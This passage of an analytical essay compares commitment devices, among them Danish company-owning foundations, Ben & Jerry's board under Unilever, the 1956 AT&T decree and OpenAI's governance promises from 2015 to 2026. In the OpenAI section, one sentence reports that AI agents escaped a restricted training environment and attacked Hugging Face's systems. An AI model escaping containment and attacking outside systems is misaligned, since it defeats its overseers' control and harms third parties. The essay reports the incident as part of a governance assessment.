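| Elastic's licence for released versions | Any user, as a defence in court | Kept |
| Motorola: reasonable licences for patents in standards | Any maker of standard products | Enforced by a court |
| WhatsApp, 2014: nothing will change for users | Regulators, in part | Data sharing began in 2016 |

Firm wording did not make these promises more reliable. Koum's "nothing", Elastic's "never" and Roosevelt's agreement to continue unless both sides ended it were all more definite than Motorola's "reasonable" terms, which held up best in court. On *Golden Balls*, explicit promises were the ones that helped predict what contestants would do, but those contestants made the decision themselves a minute later. Roosevelt and Koum were speaking for a Congress and a parent company that made their own decisions.

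The promises that held had given other people a legal right while the promiser still needed those people. Elastic's users, for example, already had the code and the licence, so Elastic did not have to do anything further. A promise not to sue is easier to secure this way than a promise to supply something. Even a perfectly drafted Hyde Park agreement would have needed American officials to keep handing over documents, and a promise to share future profits needs someone to keep paying.

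Having an alternative also helped people with a weak legal position. Programmers could move to a fork, and Britain eventually got American cooperation back by building its own weapons. WhatsApp's users could leave too, but they had to persuade their friends to move with them, and few did.

These disputes are well known, so they can't show how often such promises fail. Most owners of patents in standards sell licences without going to court, and most open-source programs never change their terms. The promises that held also required fairly little sacrifice. At the rates the judge set, Motorola's patents would have earned it about $1.8 million a year from Microsoft, and Motorola lost in the courts of a country far more powerful than itself. Of the promisers discussed here, only the United States had a decisive technology, and it could change the law.

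## Commitment devices and which have held

Elastic could change the licence on new versions of its software but not on code it had already released, because users held rights that no longer depended on the company's goodwill. That licence was a commitment device. Put exactly, a commitment device is an arrangement, made before winning, under which the winner either cannot break a promise or expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Suppose breaking the promise gains the winner *G*, and someone will then impose a loss of *C* with probability *p*. A winner who cares only about money keeps the promise if

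*p* × *C* > *G*

The developer in the earlier example could gain 30 by refusing to share. A fine of 50 deters it if there is an 80% chance of having to pay, since the expected loss is 40. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is only 25, and the developer does better by keeping the money. A fixed fine also fails if the technology earns far more than expected, because a fine of 50 would do little to deter a developer from keeping a share worth 3,000, even if it were sure to have to pay.

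Five tests of a device follow from this:

1. Has the asset or right already left the promiser's hands? If it has, the promiser has nothing left to withhold, and the size of the penalty no longer matters.
2. Who can amend the arrangement? A promiser who can rewrite it can reduce the penalty to nothing.
3. Who has *standing* (the legal right to bring a particular complaint to court), and for how long? A breach costs nothing if nobody may sue over it, or if the right to sue runs out before the gains arrive.
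4. Is the trigger measurable? A court can check whether a founder has sold shares, but will struggle to decide whether a technology has "benefited everyone".
5. Does the arrangement survive new leaders and owners? A duty that attaches to a company or a patent does, while one that rests on somebody's conscience may not.

A device doesn't have to pass all five tests. A completed gift, for example, needs no trigger. But failing the second test can make a device ineffective even if it passes the others. Guinea's transition charter barred its coup leader from standing for president in terms that anyone could check, and he avoided the ban by replacing the constitution.

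### Five kinds of device

The most complete commitment device is a transfer of assets, such as Feeney's gift of his stake to a foundation. The promiser must already own the asset, so the device is hard to apply to profits that may not exist for ten years. Giving away shares partly solves this, because the recipient also gets any later growth in their value.

An irrevocable licence lets other people use something the promiser still owns, such as code or patents, but it can't oblige the promiser to do any further work. An enforceable contract can, and courts have held companies to their promises to license patents in technical standards on fair terms. But a contract depends on somebody being willing to sue, and the parties can usually agree to change it.

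Licences and contracts also deal badly with events nobody foresaw. A guardian with the power to put a company's mission ahead of profit can respond to such events, but the public then depends on the guardian's judgement. Finally, the state can impose a rule whether or not the winner promised anything, but it can also repeal the rule, as Congress in effect did with Roosevelt's atomic agreements.

Real arrangements often combine these. A foundation that owns a company is both a transfer of assets and a guardian.

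### Danish foundations that own companies

Foundations control hundreds of Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. The founder gives shares to the foundation irrevocably. The foundation has no owners, and Danish law requires it to be independent of the founder. Its board follows a charter and can change it only with a state regulator's consent.

The foundation usually keeps control through two classes of shares. At Novo Nordisk, the foundation's shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded shares, so it holds about 77% of the votes with about 28% of the capital. Because the foundation's charter forbids it to sell those shares, no bidder can take over the company at any price.

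J.C. Jacobsen, who founded Carlsberg, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the professors who run it, so neither the brewer's managers nor its investors choose them. The arrangement has lasted about 140 years, but its terms have changed. The charter long required the foundation to own at least 51% of the brewer's shares. In 2007 the foundation got approval to lower the minimum to 25%, provided it kept 51% of the votes. This let Carlsberg issue new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control, but its share of each year's dividends fell from about half to less than a third. Novo Nordisk's foundation also came out of a change, the 1989 merger of two foundations behind rival insulin makers.

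Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. In 2018 he and his colleagues found that those in Denmark changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Some of the difference in survival must be automatic, because many companies disappear by being bought, and a foundation can refuse to sell. Founders are also more likely to endow a foundation with a healthy company than a failing one. Still, Thomsen's research has generally found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well financially as others, which is surprising because the people who control them gain nothing personally from profit.

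Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also found (2021) that such companies did better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers. Novo Nordisk's foundation reduced that distance in late 2025. After the company's share price collapsed, the foundation demanded faster changes to the company's board. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chair, so the foundation evidently had real control.

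In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that this record offers little reassurance about companies whose mission conflicts with profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes are to give the company a stable basis and to support research, hospitals and humanitarian causes. It needs dividends for most of that, so it wants roughly what other shareholders want. The same is true of the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey and uses the income to run a school.

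Danish foundations provide little evidence about whether a guardian will give up profits, but some benefit-sharing promises don't require that. A foundation that holds a company's shares can keep a promise to pass on part of the profits while the company sells its products at full price. A promise of cheap access to the technology would require the guardian to give up profits, because every discount would reduce the dividends.

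### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben & Jerry's had a guardian board whose mission conflicted with its owner's interests. Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the Vermont ice cream maker in 2000 for $326 million. To win the deal, it agreed to an eleven-seat board with limited but unusual powers, which Fried and Reiter describe in detail. Nine directors were independent, and Unilever filled the other two seats. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked.

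The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand's essential integrity. It could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else not given to the board, and it appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff ultimately answered.

Ronald Soiefer, then a senior lawyer at Unilever, thought this deal differed from others because it was permanent. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing for the directors' side, quotes him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." For about twenty years he seemed to be right. The directors say they kept a Vermont factory from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and got the company to stop using genetically modified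 ones.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that statement. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so the brand probably could not leave the territories without leaving Israel too.

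At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's board, which had not consented, sued in July to block the deal (Fortune, 2022). The merger agreement stated that breaches would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, but a judge refused one that August because the harm seemed too speculative.

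The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and later added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond growers. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and suppressed Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring anyone, and an arbitrator had already found that it acted reasonably in rejecting the first groups the board's chair chose. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been getting about $5 million a year. The 2000 agreement had guaranteed charitable contributions for only ten years. Reuters reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) that an audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls at the foundation, which disputes the finding.

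Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served. That disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the board's eight members had gone, leaving only the two linked to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The agreement restricted the removal of directors, but Magnum says these directors had become "ineligible", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

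Whether Magnum could lawfully do this is still undecided. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, because the agreement listed all of the board's powers and suing for the company was not among them. According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026), he acknowledged that this was "in tension with" the authority the agreement gave the board. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments on their own behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

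Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it would replace the foundation. The co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The old foundation expects to close at the end of the year. Sales have not suffered, growing more than 9% in the third quarter by Magnum's figure (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

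The five tests show fairly precisely where the arrangement was weak. Unilever kept the shares, the staff and the money. The board had real authority on paper, and Unilever respected it while disputes were small. But the deal did not clearly give the directors a way to take the company's own complaint to court, and it left Unilever enough control of the bylaws to change who could be a director.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

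Fried and Reiter conclude instead that the guardians had too much freedom. Investors can replace a director they appointed, and a manager who owns shares loses money when the company does badly, but neither check restrains a self-appointed guardian. Nobody can design a good bonus for the guardian either, because a mission such as benefiting society is too open-ended to measure. Critics usually conclude that guardians will do too little and give way to founders, investors and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but think guardians may also do too much and cause what the paper calls "double trouble", both damaging investors and defeating their own mission.

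The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors wanted the ice cream out of the occupied territories. Their decision ended with Zinger owning the right to sell it there indefinitely. The other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had to take him back within days. The paper identifies only one other company, Anthropic, that has combined investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit.

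The harm to Unilever's investors is harder to establish than the paper implies. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes the drop to commodity prices. Another report they cite links the chief executive's departure to a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK. The dispute certainly caused some harm, through the pension funds' sales, the lawsuits and the distraction. Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of the conflicts the paper covers.

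It is also debatable whether the directors failed because they had too much power. They had enough to start a dispute but not enough to win it, which may be worse than having either more or less. Zinger got his permanent rights because Unilever overrode the board. If the board could have enforced its veto over the trademark, his licence would have expired. That might have been bad for Unilever, and perhaps a poor use of a mission that, as Fried and Reiter note, had mostly concerned farming, the environment and charity, but it would not have been the opposite of what the directors wanted.

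Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch", like the one at Anthropic, which lets a large majority of shareholders end the guardians' role. They concede that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. That matters a lot to anyone relying on guardians to protect the public, because the guardians can then resist investors only on questions that investors don't care much about. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Investors would also suffer in a disaster themselves. Investors have no such reason to hold back over a promise to share benefits, since any money that goes to the public reduces their own returns.

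A removable guardian's power depends on who holds the votes. If dismissal takes 75% of them, guardians are safe while holders of just over 25% support them, but that protection can disappear without any amendment. Suppose friendly founders hold 30%. If the company then issues new voting shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones and the founders buy none, their share falls to 30/125, or 24%, and the other shareholders can dismiss the guardians.

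Guardians can answer to someone other than investors. An academy of scientists elects the directors of the Carlsberg Foundation, and Denmark's regulator can dismiss a foundation's board members for serious misconduct. American charities answer to state attorneys general. In Myerson's model of the island ruler, the leader could make believable promises because a court of captains could remove him, and guardians may need a similar check. But outside supervisors may know little about the business or give in to political pressure.

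Fried and Reiter also object that if guardians refuse a profitable project, rivals without guardians will take it up. This is a serious problem if the aim is to stop a dangerous product from existing, but less of one if the aim is to share money. A rival's profits do not cancel a payment already made to the public, though a company that gives away too much may fall behind.

### The 1956 AT&T decree

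All these arrangements needed the owner's agreement at the start, but the American government used a lawsuit to make AT&T share its inventions. AT&T's Bell System ran most of the country's telephone network, bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued, arguing that AT&T shut other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market, and asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

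The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all its existing patents, almost 8,000, royalty-free to nearly any American company that asked, and license future patents at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured what other companies did with Bell's patents. Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, so a patent's later citations give a rough count of the inventions that followed from it. The paper compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that other companies owned and the decree did not affect. A 2017 working version found that innovation building on Bell's patents rose by 17%, mainly because of young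 and small companies.

The published paper found that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell still controlled the network and bought from Western Electric, so a newcomer with free patents had hardly anyone to sell telephone equipment to. A right to use a technology is worth much less when the winner also controls the market for products made with it. The 17% also does not show how much customers gained, because citations count inventions rather than benefits to the public.

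The patent part of the decree was a strong commitment device. It listed what AT&T had to license, a court could enforce it, and it bound AT&T no matter who ran the company. The patents were already public documents, so a licensee could start without much help from Bell. The licences applied only to American companies, and the free ones covered only inventions AT&T had already patented, but these included the most important inventions of the period.

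The government could still make a dominant company share its patents, but it gave up its main demand, that Bell be broken up, partly because it needed the company. The Defense Department relied on Bell for weapons work and pressed the Justice Department to drop that demand. A congressional committee later criticised the settlement as far too lenient.

### The cost of rigidity

The decree's other half, the ban on new businesses, outlasted the conditions it was written for. By the 1970s telephone exchanges were becoming computers, but AT&T could not freely enter the computer business. Researchers at Bell Labs wrote Unix, an operating system that became very influential, and AT&T licensed it cheaply to universities because it could not sell it as an ordinary product. Outsiders benefited, but the ban made less and less sense. In 1982 the government and AT&T replaced the decree with an agreement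 that broke up the Bell System and let AT&T into computing.

Private gifts can be harder to change. Beryl Buck, a Californian widow who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable causes in Marin County, near San Francisco. When Shell bought the oil company four years later, the shares were worth more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, and the foundation managing the money asked a court for permission to spend some of it in poorer places nearby. It lost in 1986. A prospective winner who promises a fixed group of people a share of an unknown fortune could produce the same result on a larger scale.

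Trustees sometimes have a duty to change a founder's terms. Milton Hershey's 1909 deed of trust restricted his school to white orphan boys, and the trustees did not admit other children until the late 1960s and 1970s. Outsiders can also prevent sensible changes. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the chocolate company so that the school would not depend on a single business, but Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court and stopped them. Local workers who feared for their jobs were glad. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including some $850 million for the trust itself.

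Guardians cause a milder version of this problem even when they work well. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that needing their agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. He adds that designers should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the people now in office.

A rough calculation shows when rigidity is worth its cost. Suppose that a winner who is free to choose has a 50% chance of breaking a promise for selfish reasons, which would cost the public 100. The expected loss is 50. An unbreakable promise avoids that, but suppose there is a 10% chance that events will make keeping it harmful, at a cost of 200. The expected loss is then 20, so the public is better off with the rigid version. Now suppose an independent body must approve any change, and that it wrongly allows a fifth of the selfish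 ones and wrongly refuses three-tenths of the justified ones. The expected loss is

0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 16

That is slightly better than an unbreakable promise. If the body allowed two-fifths of the selfish changes, the loss would be 26, and the unbreakable promise would be better. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a power to amend is worth having only if the winner can't easily influence the person who holds it. Parfit's Russian gave that power to his wife. Carlsberg's foundation had to persuade a regulator to allow changes, while Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws itself.

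### The tests applied

The table includes the Giving Pledge for comparison, although nothing enforces it. The promiser could not change the terms alone in most of the devices that held. Several of these also had clear triggers, but so did Guinea's charter, which did not hold.

| Device | Already out of the promiser's hands? | Who can amend it | Who can enforce it, and for how long | Measurable trigger? | Survives new leaders and owners? | Result |
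|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge | No | The signer | Nobody | Only at death | No | Mostly undecided |
| Feeney's transfer of shares | Yes | Nobody could return the shares to him | State officials, indefinitely | None needed | Yes | Held |
| Founders Pledge contract | No | Founder and charity together | The charity, once shares are sold | Yes, a sale | Binds the founder personally | Too early to judge |
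| Charitable-asset rule, Blue Cross of California | Yes | The state | State officials, indefinitely | Partly, since someone must value the business | Yes | Held after a long dispute |
| Parliament's control of English debt after 1688 | No | Parliament | Parliament, while it controls taxes | Yes, payments due | Yes | Largely held |
| Presidential term limits | No | Legislatures, voters or courts | Courts and, in practice, protesters | Yes, a date | Yes, unless amended | About a fifth of presidents overstayed |
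| Guinea's ban on its coup leader standing | No | In practice, his government | Courts that did not resist him | Yes | Aimed at one leader | Failed |
| AstraZeneca's contract with Oxford | No | Both parties | Oxford, for a defined "pandemic period" | Partly, since AstraZeneca could declare the end | Yes | Held narrowly |
| Moderna's patent pledge | No | Moderna | Rivals, until Moderna withdrew it | Vague | Yes, until withdrawn | Withdrawn after 17 months |
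| Open-source licences for released code | Yes | Nobody, for that code | Any user, as a defence in court | None needed | Yes | Held |
| Promises on patents in standards | No | Not the owner alone | Makers of standard products, while the patents last | Only after a court sets a price | Yes | Held |
| Danish company-owning foundations | Yes | The board, with the regulator's consent | The regulator, indefinitely | Yes for votes, loosely for purposes | Yes | Held, with amendments |
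| Ben & Jerry's independent board | No | The owner, in practice; its right to do so is in dispute | Directors, for some claims of their own | Vague | Not the 2025 spin-off | Worked for two decades, then collapsed |
| AT&T decree, existing patents | Yes, in effect | The court | The Justice Department, until the patents expired | Yes, listed patents | Yes | Held |

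## OpenAI's promises from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has backed its promise to benefit humanity with several of these devices, including a nonprofit charter, a contractual limit on profits, a board that investors did not choose and an agreement with state officials. It has also changed or dropped many of its specific promises, usually giving a reason that was at least partly true.

### The founding promises

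In its December 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it would share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish their work. As a nonprofit, it was legally bound to its charitable purpose, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce. The promise of openness was much weaker, because OpenAI said in its certificate of incorporation only that it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".

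OpenAI's leaders were already planning to be less open than the announcement suggested. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. Musk agreed. OpenAI did not publish the email until 2024, during a dispute with Musk. By then it had declined to explain how it built its GPT-4 model, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 it released two models that anyone could download, but they were not its most capable ones.

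OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018, mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first.

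A fiduciary duty normally gives somebody the right to sue, but humanity cannot sue OpenAI. The nonprofit's board could rewrite the Charter, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values. OpenAI also said in the Charter that it would need substantial resources and would probably publish less for safety reasons, so anyone who read the whole document could have expected the next two changes.

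### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit had received only about $133 million by 2021. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff.

OpenAI promised that returns for the first investors would be "capped at 100x their investment" and that later investors would have lower caps. Someone who put in $10 million at the start could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

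The cap was a much better commitment device than the Charter because it was a specific number in contracts with investors, and it would still apply if OpenAI's managers left. But OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate those contracts without asking the public. The Economist reported in 2023 that they had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in less than four years.

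OpenAI also promised to withhold AGI from Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. In October 2025 the two companies gave the job of verifying AGI to an independent panel. In April 2026 they dropped the clause that had made their deal depend on reaching AGI.

### A fifth of the computing power

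In July 2023 OpenAI started a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The promise covered only compute secured by then, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2% of the new total.

OpenAI's management could change the allocation at any time, and outsiders could not check it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the work told Fortune that the team never received the promised share. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups, which could be sensible, but it published no figures showing that those groups received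 the rest of the promised computing power.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need anyone's permission and owed no duty to maximise investors' profits. OpenAI had told the public that the board's power to act in this way would keep the company true to its mission.

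More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted for it left the board. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified in court about the dismissal.

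The directors legally controlled the company, but they could not make its researchers stay. Unlike Myerson's captains, who could depose their leader, OpenAI's employees sided with theirs. They also had a financial reason to do so, because the dismissal threatened a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The directors also gave employees almost no details of what Altman had done, so even an employee who cared only about the mission had little reason to support them. A board with a clearer case might have kept more of the staff. The episode shows that a nonprofit board needs more than the right to dismiss a successful chief executive in order to overrule one, but it doesn't prove that a board can never do so. Fried and Reiter, by contrast, treat the episode as a warning about giving guardians too much power.

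### From a cap to a stake

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business and give the nonprofit shares in return. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did because there were many strong competitors.

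OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and said it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

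As a simplified example, suppose the capped claims of investors and employees total $1 trillion and are paid in full before the nonprofit gets anything. If the company eventually distributes *x* trillion dollars, the nonprofit gets (*x* − 1) trillion under the cap, or nothing if *x* is below 1, and 0.26*x* trillion under the 26% stake.

| Total distributed ($ trillion) | Nonprofit's share under the cap ($ trillion) | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake ($ trillion) |
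|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.6 |

The stake is worth more if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but the cap is worth far more if OpenAI earns more than any company ever has. The cap was therefore a promise about the outcome that worries people most, in which one developer wins a decisive technology. If the only possibilities were $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion, a 2% chance of the larger one would be enough for the cap to give the nonprofit more on average than the stake.

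This result depends on the total of the capped claims, which is not public. If the total started at $1 trillion and grew by 20% a year, it would exceed $10 trillion after 13 years, and the nonprofit would then get nothing from a $10 trillion distribution. The cap also would have given the nonprofit little money in the near future, whereas the Foundation can already sell shares or borrow against them.

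The Foundation also has rights to additional shares, which OpenAI has said depend on its share price rising more than tenfold after fifteen years. These shares would help most if OpenAI were very successful, but the Foundation would need 90% of a $10 trillion company to match the $9 trillion in the table. New investment has reduced its existing stake to about 22.5%, which would be worth $2.25 trillion at that valuation, though such dilution doesn't necessarily make the Foundation poorer.

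Altman's reason for removing the cap is not entirely convincing. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits moderate, investors never reach the cap and lose nothing by keeping it. They gain from its removal mainly if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. However, complicated caps can also put off new investors and make it harder to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI may have just wanted a simpler structure.

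### What the Foundation owns and gives

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity, and an estimated $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

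That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was, because it had held the shares for only two months. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc* reports that the nonprofit had total assets of $14.7 million in 2024, when it made 22 grants worth $7.6 million. Almost all of the new wealth is also in shares of a company that the public cannot yet invest in, so the Foundation would have to find buyers before it could turn many of those shares into grants.

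Giving has since increased. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from December 2026, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. According to Inside Philanthropy (2026), Taylor had talked of giving $1 billion in 2026 for medical research, AI safety, communities and help with AI's economic effects. The approvals appear to fulfil most of what he said, though much of the money had not yet been paid.

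OpenAI has also kept a smaller promise that named an amount. In July 2025 it said it would give $50 million to nonprofits and community groups, and it did so within a year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that 208 organisations shared the first $40.5 million in December 2025, and Inside Philanthropy reports that another $9.5 million followed in June 2026.

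The Foundation's largest promise, $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI, will take longer to judge. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) notes that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money. At $1 billion a year, paying it all out would take 25 years. Private foundations must pay out 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, but that rule does not apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one.

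A public share sale would make it easier for the Foundation to raise cash. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. In September Altman ruled out selling shares that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, likewise reports that the market was not the reason for the delay. A sale would also bring in many new shareholders who might press for higher profits, but they could not elect the company's directors because only the Foundation has the right to appoint them.

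### Conditions from California and Delaware

That right was one of the attorneys general's conditions for allowing the recapitalisation. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had negotiated concessions to protect the charity's assets, prioritise safety and keep OpenAI in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar terms.

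Under these terms, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. When directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, and the committee's chair cannot be one of the company's directors. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

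OpenAI would probably have given up much more without this pressure, since its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. As with Blue Cross of California, officials who could block the deal got better terms than managers had offered. But these terms mostly concern control and safety. They don't restore the profit cap, and they let the Foundation decide how fast to give money away.

### The first year under the conditions

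OpenAI met the clearest condition, the one about directors. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the restructuring, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

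The criticism is reasonable, because the other nine directors have duties to both organisations and can outvote the two. They can hardly act as an independent check on decisions they made at the company. The *Report Card* also lists possible conflicts of interest. For example, about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Such personal stakes make an independent review more important, though they do not prove that the contract was bad.

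Whether OpenAI has put safety first is harder to judge. In July 2026 it disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a restricted training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office is investigating. The *Report Card* says that OpenAI has dismantled four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them, including the superalignment team, had closed in 2024. It also criticizes OpenAI for removing the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return. The new wording closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so this change seems less important than the team closures.

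OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in charge and now has far more money to carry out its mission. The OpenAI Foundation lists reducing AI's risks as one of its three main programmes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed other safety incidents and asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. It has not shown outsiders how often the safety committee has delayed a release or demanded changes, which would be the best evidence that the condition works.

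### Why Musk's lawsuit failed

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court to enforce the original promise, claiming they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. Brockman testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion.

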